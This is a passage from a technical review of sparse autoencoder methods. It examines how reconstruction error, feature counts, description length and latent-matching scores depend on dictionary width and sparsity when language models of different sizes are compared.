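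$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and shrinks faster when $k$ is larger. The second term doesn't depend on width. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the hidden size, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that size.

For an SAE with $2^{17}$ latents (131,072) and $k = 32$, the two terms are 0.220 and 0.199, so the predicted error is 0.419. Doubling $k$ to 64 lowers it to 0.374. Keeping $k$ at 32 and quadrupling the width to $2^{19}$ gives 0.375, which is practically the same. Other pairs of settings reach this level too:

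| Width | $k$ | Predicted error | Tokens on which the average latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 180 | 0.375 | 0.55% |
| 131,072 | 64 | 0.374 | 0.049% |
| 524,288 | 32 | 0.375 | 0.0061% |
| 2,097,152 | 20 | 0.372 | 0.00095% |

The average latent in the first SAE fires almost 600 times as often as in the last. The evidence in the previous sections suggests that these SAEs would also differ in how much they split features and how much they mix them. Equal error therefore doesn't determine a single dictionary for each model. The researcher still has to set either width or $k$ by some other rule, and the earlier objections to that rule still apply.

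Longer training can also compensate for a narrower SAE. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with 32K latents had an FVU of 0.319 after 1.28 billion tokens, while one with 128K latents had an FVU of 0.327 after 128 million. By error alone, the two are nearly equivalent, but the wider one was far from fully trained. With 1.28 billion tokens, its FVU would have been 0.280.

### Error that more latents don't remove

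The second term in the formula is a floor on the error. At $k = 32$ it makes up almost half of the error in the example above, and no increase in width would bring the error down to 0.19. If one model has a higher floor than another, matching their errors at the same $k$ may be impossible.

This may already be the case for two of the models mentioned here. In the formula Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B at $k = 32$, FVU approaches 0.24 as width and data increase without limit. Their SAE for Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.204 with only 32K latents. They don't restate $k$ for the Qwen runs, but if it was also 32, the Llama SAE would need more active latents to match this error.

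Gao and colleagues suggested that a floor on the error could come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) adds another possible cause. A small number of active latents can only combine into a flat region of the activation space, so if the activations lie on a curved surface, part of each activation lies outside that region.

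To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as width increased, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096. They tested no wider SAEs, so this remaining error only approximates a floor.

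The same researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' formula separately to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. Their results complicate the finding that error falls more slowly with width in larger models. Across three layers of the 2B model, the exponent seemed to drop from 0.23 to 0.12 when the fit left out the error floor, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included one. The apparent slowdown was therefore mostly due to a higher floor.

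This distinction matters when matching reconstruction error across models, because a wider SAE can eventually compensate for error that falls slowly with width but can't reduce error below a floor. *Gemma Scope* includes enough widths to estimate floors at only six layers, and its widest SAEs were probably the furthest from convergence, so the estimates are rough.

The constants don't carry over between studies either. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version of the formula to TopK SAEs with 16K, 32K and 64K latents. The fit gives a floor of 0.076 at $k = 32$, compared with 0.199 for GPT-4. Three widths spanning a factor of four are a weak basis for estimating a floor, but a researcher still can't use the GPT-4 constants to choose widths for another model.

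### Objections to matching by error

Gao and colleagues themselves wrote that comparing errors across widths is "not a fair comparison". An SAE with more latents to choose from can convey more information through its choice of which ones to activate, so a low error is easier to reach. Giving the larger model a wider dictionary until the errors match relies on exactly this advantage. (The next section covers description length, which charges for it.)

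They also describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction. Any two models would then match at zero error, and we could learn nothing about either from their dictionaries. Their formula doesn't capture this case, since it has a floor of 0.267 at $k = 1$. The floors are therefore best understood as describing the range of settings researchers have tried, rather than as true limits.

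Even at realistic settings, a low reconstruction error does not reliably indicate good latents. As the previous section explained, an SAE with too low an L0 can reconstruct better by learning the wrong directions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares widths of 4K, 16K and 64K. Wider SAEs generally preserved more of the model's predictive performance, but most types did worse on a test that removes an unwanted association from a classifier by switching off a few latents. This decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off. Matryoshka SAEs instead generally improved with width.

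Models can also differ greatly even when their reconstruction errors are equal. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), TopK SAEs explained about the same share of variance in Pythia-70M as in a copy of the model with its initial random weights. The paper attributes this to patterns in the text, which produce patterns in the activations with or without training, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when the model has learned nothing.

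### How massive activations distort FVU

Matching by error also requires an error measure that means the same thing in each model. FVU often doesn't, because many models produce a few activations far larger than the rest. These massive activations often occur on the first token of a sequence and put most of the variance in a single direction, as the background section described.

Delisle and Tan separate the error along this direction from the rest. If the direction carries a share $w$ of the variance, then

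$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Content FVU is the share of variance outside the dominant direction that the SAE fails to explain. In the SAEs studied, error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so content FVU is approximately $\text{FVU}/(1 - w)$, where $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the total variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the ordinary FVU was 0.0004 and the content FVU was 0.33.

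They trained SAEs with $k = 64$ and an expansion factor of 4 on the middle layers of four Pythia models, which allows a direct comparison across sizes:

| Pythia model | Variance in the dominant direction | FVU | Content FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| 160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |

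The 70M model has the worst SAE by ordinary FVU but the best by content FVU, so someone matching the four models would widen its dictionary if they used the first measure and narrow it if they used the second. Content FVU rises with every step in model size, even though the SAEs also grow from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. This fits the earlier finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct at a fixed $k$.

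The distortion varies between public suites. Delisle and Tan divided content FVU by ordinary FVU for about 50 released SAEs. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope* and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 2.1 for the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs they tested, which were all for the 1B model, and 98.8 for *Qwen-Scope*.

The *Qwen-Scope* figure is high because the Qwen Team excluded extremely large activations from training. Removing about 0.8% of tokens from the evaluation brought the ratio down to roughly 1.03 at the early and middle layers. It also lowered the ordinary FVU at some layers and raised it at others. For Qwen3-8B at $k = 50$, FVU fell from 1.02 to 0.24 at layer 7 but rose from 0.07 to 0.28 at layer 30. The SAE reconstructed the largest activations very badly at layer 7 but well at layer 30, where their huge variance made the overall error look small.

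The length of the test documents also affects FVU, because the first token makes up a larger share of short documents. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, FVU was 0.024 on sequences of 128 tokens and 0.119 on sequences of 2,049. Content FVU changed much less, from 0.194 to 0.178. Two published FVU values may therefore differ by a factor of five even when the model and dictionary are the same.

Rescaling every activation to the same length removes most of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE had a ratio of 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on rescaled ones. Gao and colleagues measured error on rescaled activations, and so did Koriagin and colleagues, so massive activations probably don't explain their results on model size. Zaher and colleagues instead divided each token's error by the squared length of that token's activation and left out the highest and lowest 5% of values.

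Content FVU also has a drawback, since it ignores a direction that the model may use. When Delisle and Tan replaced the dominant component with its average for each token position, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss didn't change, but Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.58 to 4.44. Qwen's dominant direction evidently carries more information than the token's position. A comparison that uses content FVU should therefore also include a measure based on the model's predictions.

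### Delta loss and equivalent compute

Delta loss is such a measure, and it counts an error only if it affects what the model predicts. Within one model, it usually tracks reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied only the width, and found that the two followed a clean power law. The relationship does not hold between models. In the Pythia table, the SAE for the 1.4B model has about twice the content FVU of the one for the 70M model but a considerably lower delta loss.

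Delta loss can be negative, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports for all four of its subject models, which have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. A perfect reconstruction gives a delta loss of zero, so a negative value means the SAE has changed the activations in a way that happens to help prediction. Two SAEs with equal delta loss may therefore differ in how accurately they reconstruct the original activations.

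A given delta loss also becomes more serious as the subject model grows, because improvements in prediction get more expensive. Gao and colleagues' alternative is to ask how much pretraining compute a model would need to predict as well as the one with the SAE inserted. Suppose that prediction loss falls with compute $C$ as $E + aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. If a model has a loss of $\ell$ and the SAE adds $\Delta$, the equivalent compute $C'$ is given by

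$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\ell - E}\right)^{-1/b}.$$

For example, if $E = 1.7$ and $b = 0.15$, a delta loss of 0.1 in a small model with a loss of 3.2 is equivalent to keeping 65% of its compute. For a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute, whose loss would be 2.23, the same delta loss is equivalent to keeping only 32%. By this standard, matching the two models by delta loss would mean using a much worse SAE for the larger one.

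The Pythia results allow a rough version of this calculation with real models. Without an SAE, the 1.4B model has a loss of 3.19 and the 6.9B model has a loss of 2.97. Inserting the SAE raises the larger model's loss to 3.20, slightly worse than the unmodified 1.4B model. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The 6.9B model with its SAE therefore performs about as well as a model trained with 20% of its compute. For the 1.4B model, interpolating between model sizes gives an equivalent figure between 45% and 75%.

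Equivalent compute is the easiest of these measures to interpret across sizes, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way. OpenAI has one for GPT-4, and Pythia is another. The measure is harder to apply to instruction-tuned models because their loss depends on more than pretraining compute.

A more common score, the share of loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations, avoids this requirement but is a poor substitute. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even bad reconstructions score well. The increase probably also differs a lot between models, since replacing just the dominant direction with its mean raised the loss by 0.3 in Gemma 2 9B and by 5.9 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

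### Matching two sizes of Gemma 2

Delisle and Tan's measurements of *Gemma Scope* show how much the choice of measure and method can affect a comparison. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the model, the SAE with 16K latents and an L0 of 42 had an FVU of 0.245. At layer 21 of the 9B model, also about halfway through, the SAE with 16K latents and an L0 of 35 had an FVU of 0.249. These FVUs are nearly equal, but the content FVUs were 0.305 and 0.386, respectively.

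To bring the 9B model's content FVU down to 0.305, a researcher could raise L0 or use a wider SAE. Estimating from the nearest measured SAEs gives the following options:

| Gemma 2 SAE | Width | L0 | Tokens on which the average latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, the reference | 16K | 42 | 0.26% |
| 9B, matched on FVU | 16K | 35 | 0.21% |
| 9B, matched on content FVU by raising L0 | 16K | About 90 | 0.56% |
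| 9B, matched on content FVU by widening | 128K | About 40 | 0.03% |

The average latent in the 9B model fires about twice as often as in the 2B model with the higher L0, but about one-eighth as often with the wider SAE. A researcher studying how specific the latents are could therefore report opposite trends with model size depending on this choice, and could correctly state in either case that the SAEs had equal content error.

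A researcher who wants to match by error should therefore do it twice, once by changing L0 at a fixed width and once by changing width at a fixed L0. If a difference between the models has the same sign both times, unequal reconstruction is unlikely to explain it. The researcher should measure error on the same text, cut into sequences of the same length, and report content FVU and delta loss for every SAE.

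## Counting features in ways meant not to depend on width

Researchers who match SAEs by error must still choose a width, and width strongly affects the most obvious measure of how much a model represents, the number of latents that ever fire. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, reports this number for six SAEs that differ only in width, all with $k = 32$ and the same 50,000 vectors for a single concept ("Monster"). In the SAE with 2,048 latents, 1,497 fired at least once, compared with 9,228 in the SAE with 65,536. The number of live latents grew roughly with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width about doubled it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also found more live latents when language-model SAEs started with larger dictionaries.

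In a public suite, the number of live latents can be almost the same as the dictionary width. Hardly any latents in *Qwen-Scope* are dead, so a researcher would count about 32K for Qwen3-1.7B and 64K for Qwen3-8B. The larger model appears to have twice as many features only because its dictionary is twice as wide. The count also depends on the training method, because most latents can die without the countermeasures that Gao and colleagues tested. Shi and colleagues therefore treat this count as a measure of how much of the dictionary is in use, and say that further tests are needed to identify live latents with the model's features.

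### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight each latent by how much it is used. They add up the activation strengths $z_{i,s}$ of latent $i$ over all samples $s$ and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share $p_i$, and the effective number of features $F$ comes from the entropy $H$ of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}.$$

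If four latents have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and $F$ is 2.6, although all four are live. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has dimensions.

The correction can be large. For one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 of an SAE's 32,768 latents fired, but the effective number was 5,600.

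Rare latents count for little in this measure, and there is some reason to discount them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that reappeared when an SAE was retrained from another random starting point fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the rest fired on 0.18%. But discounting rare latents could hide a real difference between model sizes. Suppose a small model has 10,000 equally common features, of which 100 are active on a typical token. A larger model has the same features plus a million rare ones, each active on one token in 100,000. If all features are equally strong when active, $F$ rises from 10,000 to about 20,600, while the true number of features rises about a hundredfold.

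The formula also allows splitting to raise the count. If every latent splits into two that each take half of its activation, $F$ doubles. Whether the measure changes with width therefore depends on how the SAE behaves as it grows, which Bereska and colleagues tested directly. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which comes out longer when the ruler is shorter.

Their test used small networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each input had 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal indicating which group mattered, and the network had to determine whether that group contained an odd number of ones. The task limits how many meaningful features there can be. The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons (32 to 1,024 latents) and L1 penalties from 0.01 to 10. The effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty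 was 0.1 or more, but kept growing over the whole range when it was 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting. That is surprising, because pressure for sparsity caused latents to split in the experiments described earlier. A weak penalty may instead let the SAE spread one feature over many latents that fire together, which would also raise $F$. In either case, the plateau shows that the count can stop depending on width once the penalty is strong enough. The count still depends on the penalty, and the paper lists sensitivity to L1 strength among its limitations. Using 0.1 for every model wouldn't solve this, since the same penalty may not give the same sparsity on two models.

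### What "identical configurations" means

Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts vary with the SAE, but argue that comparisons remain valid because "networks analyzed under identical configurations yield meaningful relative differences". This is reasonable when the networks have the same hidden size, as in the paper's comparisons of a network before and after a change in its training. When hidden sizes differ, "identical" can mean either the same ratio of dictionary width to layer width or the same number of latents, which is the problem described in the background section. The paper uses both meanings. In one set of experiments, every dictionary was four times as wide as the layer. In another, on small transformers compressed to different sizes, every dictionary had 100 latents.

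The choice matters whenever the count hasn't levelled off. Suppose that $F$ is still growing in proportion to width and equals 30% of it in both models:

| | Small model | Large model, same width | Large model, same expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Width | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Effective features | 9,830 | 9,830 | 19,661 |
| Effective features per dimension | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

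The larger model has the same number of features and half as much superposition when the dictionaries have equal widths, but twice as many features and the same superposition when they have equal expansion factors. Both results come entirely from the choice of dictionary widths. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower rule, keeping the SAE design and training settings fixed within each model family and changing only the width. This suits its purpose of comparing widths, but it doesn't determine which widths to compare across models.

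One way around the problem is to compare relative changes, as Bereska and colleagues did when they studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. They divided each network's count by the count for the same network without such training, then compared the ratios across networks with 8 to 512 hidden neurons. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in narrow networks and increased it in wide ones. The dictionaries grew with the networks, and since $F$ can't exceed the dictionary's width, the smallest networks could have at most 32 effective features. That limit could have kept the count in small networks from rising as much, but it wouldn't explain why the count fell.

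To compare the counts themselves, a researcher would widen each model's SAE until $F$ stopped growing and then compare the plateaus. Past that point, it wouldn't matter whether the SAEs had equal widths or equal expansion factors. So far, the evidence for a plateau comes from the small parity networks. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs of a single width for Pythia-70M, and they report convergence there as the number of text samples increases.

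### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule for choosing the width and L0. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who has the decoder. For every active latent, the sender must specify which one it is and how strongly it fires. With $D$ latents, naming one takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If the strength takes $B$ bits, the description length (DL) per token is at most about

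$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This offsets some of the advantage that wide SAEs have when researchers compare them by error alone, but the penalty for width is small. With 32,768 latents and $B = 7$, each active latent takes 22 bits to describe. Doubling the width raises this to 23 bits, so the wider SAE has a shorter description if L0 can fall by more than about 4% without increasing the error.

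For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it explains 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

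To choose an SAE by this method, a researcher first sets a limit on the error, either in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions, and then trains SAEs with many combinations of width and L0 that stay within the limit. For each SAE, the researcher rounds the activation strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, calculates the entropy of each latent's rounded values, and adds up the entropies. The researcher then chooses the SAE with the lowest total. Entropy gives a more accurate count of the bits needed than the formula above because a good code uses fewer bits for common values.

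Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. They also cite earlier experiments on artificial data, where entropy dipped similarly when the dictionary had the correct number of features.

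It's less clear that language-model SAEs have such a minimum at a practical width. The table below returns to the four combinations of width and $k$ from the previous section that have nearly the same predicted error. The last two columns add the cost of sending the dictionary itself, assuming 4,096 dimensions, 16 bits per number and 100 million tokens of text:

| Width | $k$ | Bits per active latent | Bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
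|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 180 | 22 | 3,960 | 21 | 3,981 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 24 | 1,536 | 86 | 1,622 |
| 524,288 | 32 | 26 | 832 | 344 | 1,176 |
| 2,097,152 | 20 | 28 | 560 | 1,374 | 1,934 |

Excluding the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the narrow, dense code in the first row needs seven times as many bits as the wide, sparse one in the last, and the description keeps getting shorter as the width grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out because it takes a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the amount of text grows. If it is included, the best width depends on how much text the researcher assumes, rising from 524,288 latents for 100 million tokens to 2,097,152 for a billion. The dictionary also takes more bits as hidden size increases, so including it would favour narrower dictionaries for larger models, regardless of how many features those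 models have.

Minimizing description length can still discourage some splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and describing which latents fire takes 0.94 bits per token with two latents and 0.95 with three, so splitting makes the description slightly longer. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, the figures are 0.94 and 0.86, so splitting makes it shorter. Minimizing description length thus allows a separate latent for a combination that occurs often enough, whether or not the model represents that combination as a single feature.

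To compare models of different sizes, a researcher could select the SAE with the shortest description for each model and count its live latents. The researcher would no longer set the width directly, but the count would depend on the error limit, and comparable limits are hard to choose for different models, as the previous section showed. The method also needs a full set of SAEs for each model, which Ayonrinde and colleagues name as a limitation.

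The count would also depend on the type of dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used description length to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions. On DINOv3, a vision model, the grouped dictionaries gave shorter descriptions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. An ordinary SAE would need several latents for such a concept. If more of a larger model's concepts were multidimensional, or if those concepts had more dimensions, a count of single directions would rise even if the number of concepts stayed the same.

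### Counting parts of the model's weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs on each token. Training reduces the number of subcomponents predicted to be needed, while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when the others are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. Some of these combinations are random, and others are found by an adversarial search for those that change the output most.

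This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. If the method replaced one general subcomponent with many specialised ones and marked only one as needed on each token, some tests would leave the others switched on, and their added contributions would make the output wrong. There is no such test for an SAE, because its inactive latents always contribute nothing.

To see whether the number of live subcomponents depends on the number available, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents in their main decomposition. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.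 When the transcoder width increased from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion.

They also checked for splitting by comparing directions. In one type of transcoder, 57% of the live latents in the smaller version had more than one close match in the larger version. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one in the largest. Part of that gap may arise because subcomponents from different runs generally don't match well. Even between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the same type of transcoder. The number of subcomponents could therefore stay stable even if each run found a different set.

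The result comes from one language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories, but they show the counts only for the 67-million-parameter model. They haven't used the method to compare models of different sizes from one family, and they list larger models as future work.

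Such a comparison would have to account for settings other than capacity. The training loss has one weight for using few subcomponents and another for penalising those that are needed often, and both usually need retuning for a new model. Retuning could change the count between two models, because if the second weight is too low, the method tends to find fewer subcomponents that each do several unrelated things. The count also depends on how "live" is defined. With a different cutoff, based on a subcomponent's average importance, the main decomposition had 9,972 live subcomponents, over 40% more than in the capacity test.

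The subcomponents also don't capture everything the model does. With only those marked as needed switched on, the model predicted about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. If this percentage differed between model sizes, the counts would cover different fractions of what each model does. A similar problem arises when SAEs have unequal reconstruction error.

Finally, these are counts of pieces of weight matrices, and larger models usually have more matrices. The method decomposes 24 matrices in the four-layer model, so it would decompose 144 in a 24-layer model with the same design. A higher total in the deeper model could just reflect its depth. Dividing by the number of layers would help, but the four-layer model's layers had between 848 and 3,709 live subcomponents each, so a comparison based on one or two layers could depend heavily on which ones the researcher picked.

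## Matching latents between models, and how much two runs on one model differ

Two models can have the same number of features but share few of them. To find out which features they share, a researcher has to pair the latents of one model's SAE with those of the other's. Some latents will have no partner, but this alone isn't evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs trained on the same model also leave many latents unpaired.

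### Pairing latents when the activation spaces differ

Within one model, a researcher can compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Between models this doesn't work. Directions in 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions have no cosine similarity, and even at equal hidden sizes the dimensions of two separately trained models don't correspond. The usual substitute is to run both models on the same text and compare when their latents fire. If $z_i(t)$ is the strength of latent $i$ in the first model on token $t$, and $w_j(t)$ is the strength of latent $j$ in the second, their correlation is

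$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z_i(t) - \bar{z}_i)(w_j(t) - \bar{w}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_i(t) - \bar{z}_i)^2 \, \sum_t (w_j(t) - \bar{w}_j)^2}}.$$

Both models need the same tokenizer, or their tokens won't line up.

Feature splitting lowers these correlations. Suppose a latent in the small model's SAE fires on 1% of tokens, and the large model's SAE has four latents that each fire on a quarter of those tokens. If every latent is either on or off, each of the four has a correlation of about 0.5 with the small model's latent. With a cutoff of 0.7, none of the five would be matched, although both models represent the same thing.

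The researcher must also decide whether several latents may share a counterpart. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if another latent is already matched to it. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. In the example above, many-to-one matching with a cutoff of 0.4 would match all four specific latents, while one-to-one matching would leave three of them unmatched.

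Unequal widths limit how high a one-to-one matching score can be. If one SAE has 16K latents and the other has 64K, at most 16K pairs are possible, which would cover all of the narrow dictionary but only 25% of the wide one. A score that divides the number of matched latents in both dictionaries by their combined total could reach at most 40%. Using the same expansion factor for models of different sizes causes the same problem. The hidden sizes of Gemma 3 270M and 27B differ by a factor of 8.4, so at most 12% of the larger model's latents could have a partner. A study should therefore report the number of pairs as a share of each dictionary.

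### Similarity of whole dictionaries

Matching can also be a first step towards comparing how two dictionaries arrange their latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent with the latent in the other dictionary whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, line breaks or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one word among the five tokens that activated each latent most strongly. After they also removed many-to-one pairs, about 20% typically remained.

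They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using two measures that don't require a shared space. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the minor directions of variation in each set, then finds combinations of one model's dimensions that correlate, across the pairs, with combinations of the other's. The score is the average of these correlations, so it is 1 if a linear transformation turns one set of directions into the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a stricter measure, computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then checks whether these distances rank in the same order in both models.

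For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The table shows this result beside others from the same study:

| SAEs compared | Widths | Expansion factors | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, layers 11 and 21 | 16K, 16K | 7.1, 4.6 | 0.70 |
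| Pythia 70M and 160M, layers 2 and 3 | 32K, 32K | 64, 43 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 64K, 32K | 16, 8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and instruction-tuned, layer 12 | 16K, 16K | 8, 8 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 70M, two random seeds, average over layers | 32K, 32K | 64, 64 | 0.38 |
| One-layer TinyStories model, two random seeds | 16K, 16K | 16, 16 | 0.94 |

Beating random pairing shows that the correlations found real counterparts, but not how similar the two sizes of Gemma are compared with two runs on one model. The last two rows of the table lead to very different conclusions about that. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Lan and colleagues trained the Pythia SAEs in the fifth row on only 100 million tokens, and in their experiments with such SAEs only 2% to 4% of pairs survived the filters. A fair baseline for the 0.70 would compare two SAEs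 for Gemma 2 2B with each other, and likewise two for 9B, all with the same settings and training as the SAEs in the cross-size comparison.

The filters also raise the score. In the TinyStories model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. For the 70M and 160M Pythia models, removing many-to-one pairs raised the score in the table from 0.03 to 0.35. The result for Gemma therefore applies only to the minority of latents with obvious counterparts and does not show what the rest represent.

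This selection may also be why Lan and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied SAE width. They compared 16K latents for Pythia 70M with 24K for Pythia 160M, and 32K with 49K, keeping the expansion factors equal in each comparison. SVCCA averages over the pairs that remain, so latents without a partner don't lower it. The ceiling on one-to-one matching would instead limit the number of pairs.

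The number of pairs affects the score too. For 228 pairs of latents about time in the Pythia models, random pairing gave 0.05, but for 24 pairs about emotions it gave 0.15. So scores for small groups of latents need their own random baselines. The score for 21 pairs about countries in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B was 0.39, which wasn't significantly above the 0.17 from random pairing.

Matching latents in wider dictionaries requires more text. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens. With an L0 of 50, the average latent in a 16K dictionary fires about 69 times over those tokens, which is enough to estimate a correlation roughly, while the average latent in a 1M dictionary fires about once.

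### Two runs on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32K latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They matched latents between the SAEs twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

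Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131K latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

Many latents without a partner still have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where it would fire. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. If the two SAEs had come from a small and a large model, a researcher could easily have reported this latent as something only one model had learned.

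In Pythia 160M, the share of latents that two runs had in common fell as the SAE became wider and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also report that this share tends to be larger in smaller models. The Llama SAEs had more latents than the Pythia ones at the same expansion factor, so this trend may come from width, model size or both.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses many more seeds, 96 in its main experiment. It calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do. The effect of width on these shares varies from model to model:

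| Model and layer | Share of latents | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | Stable | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| | Unstable | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | Stable | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| | Unstable | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Stable | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| | Unstable | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

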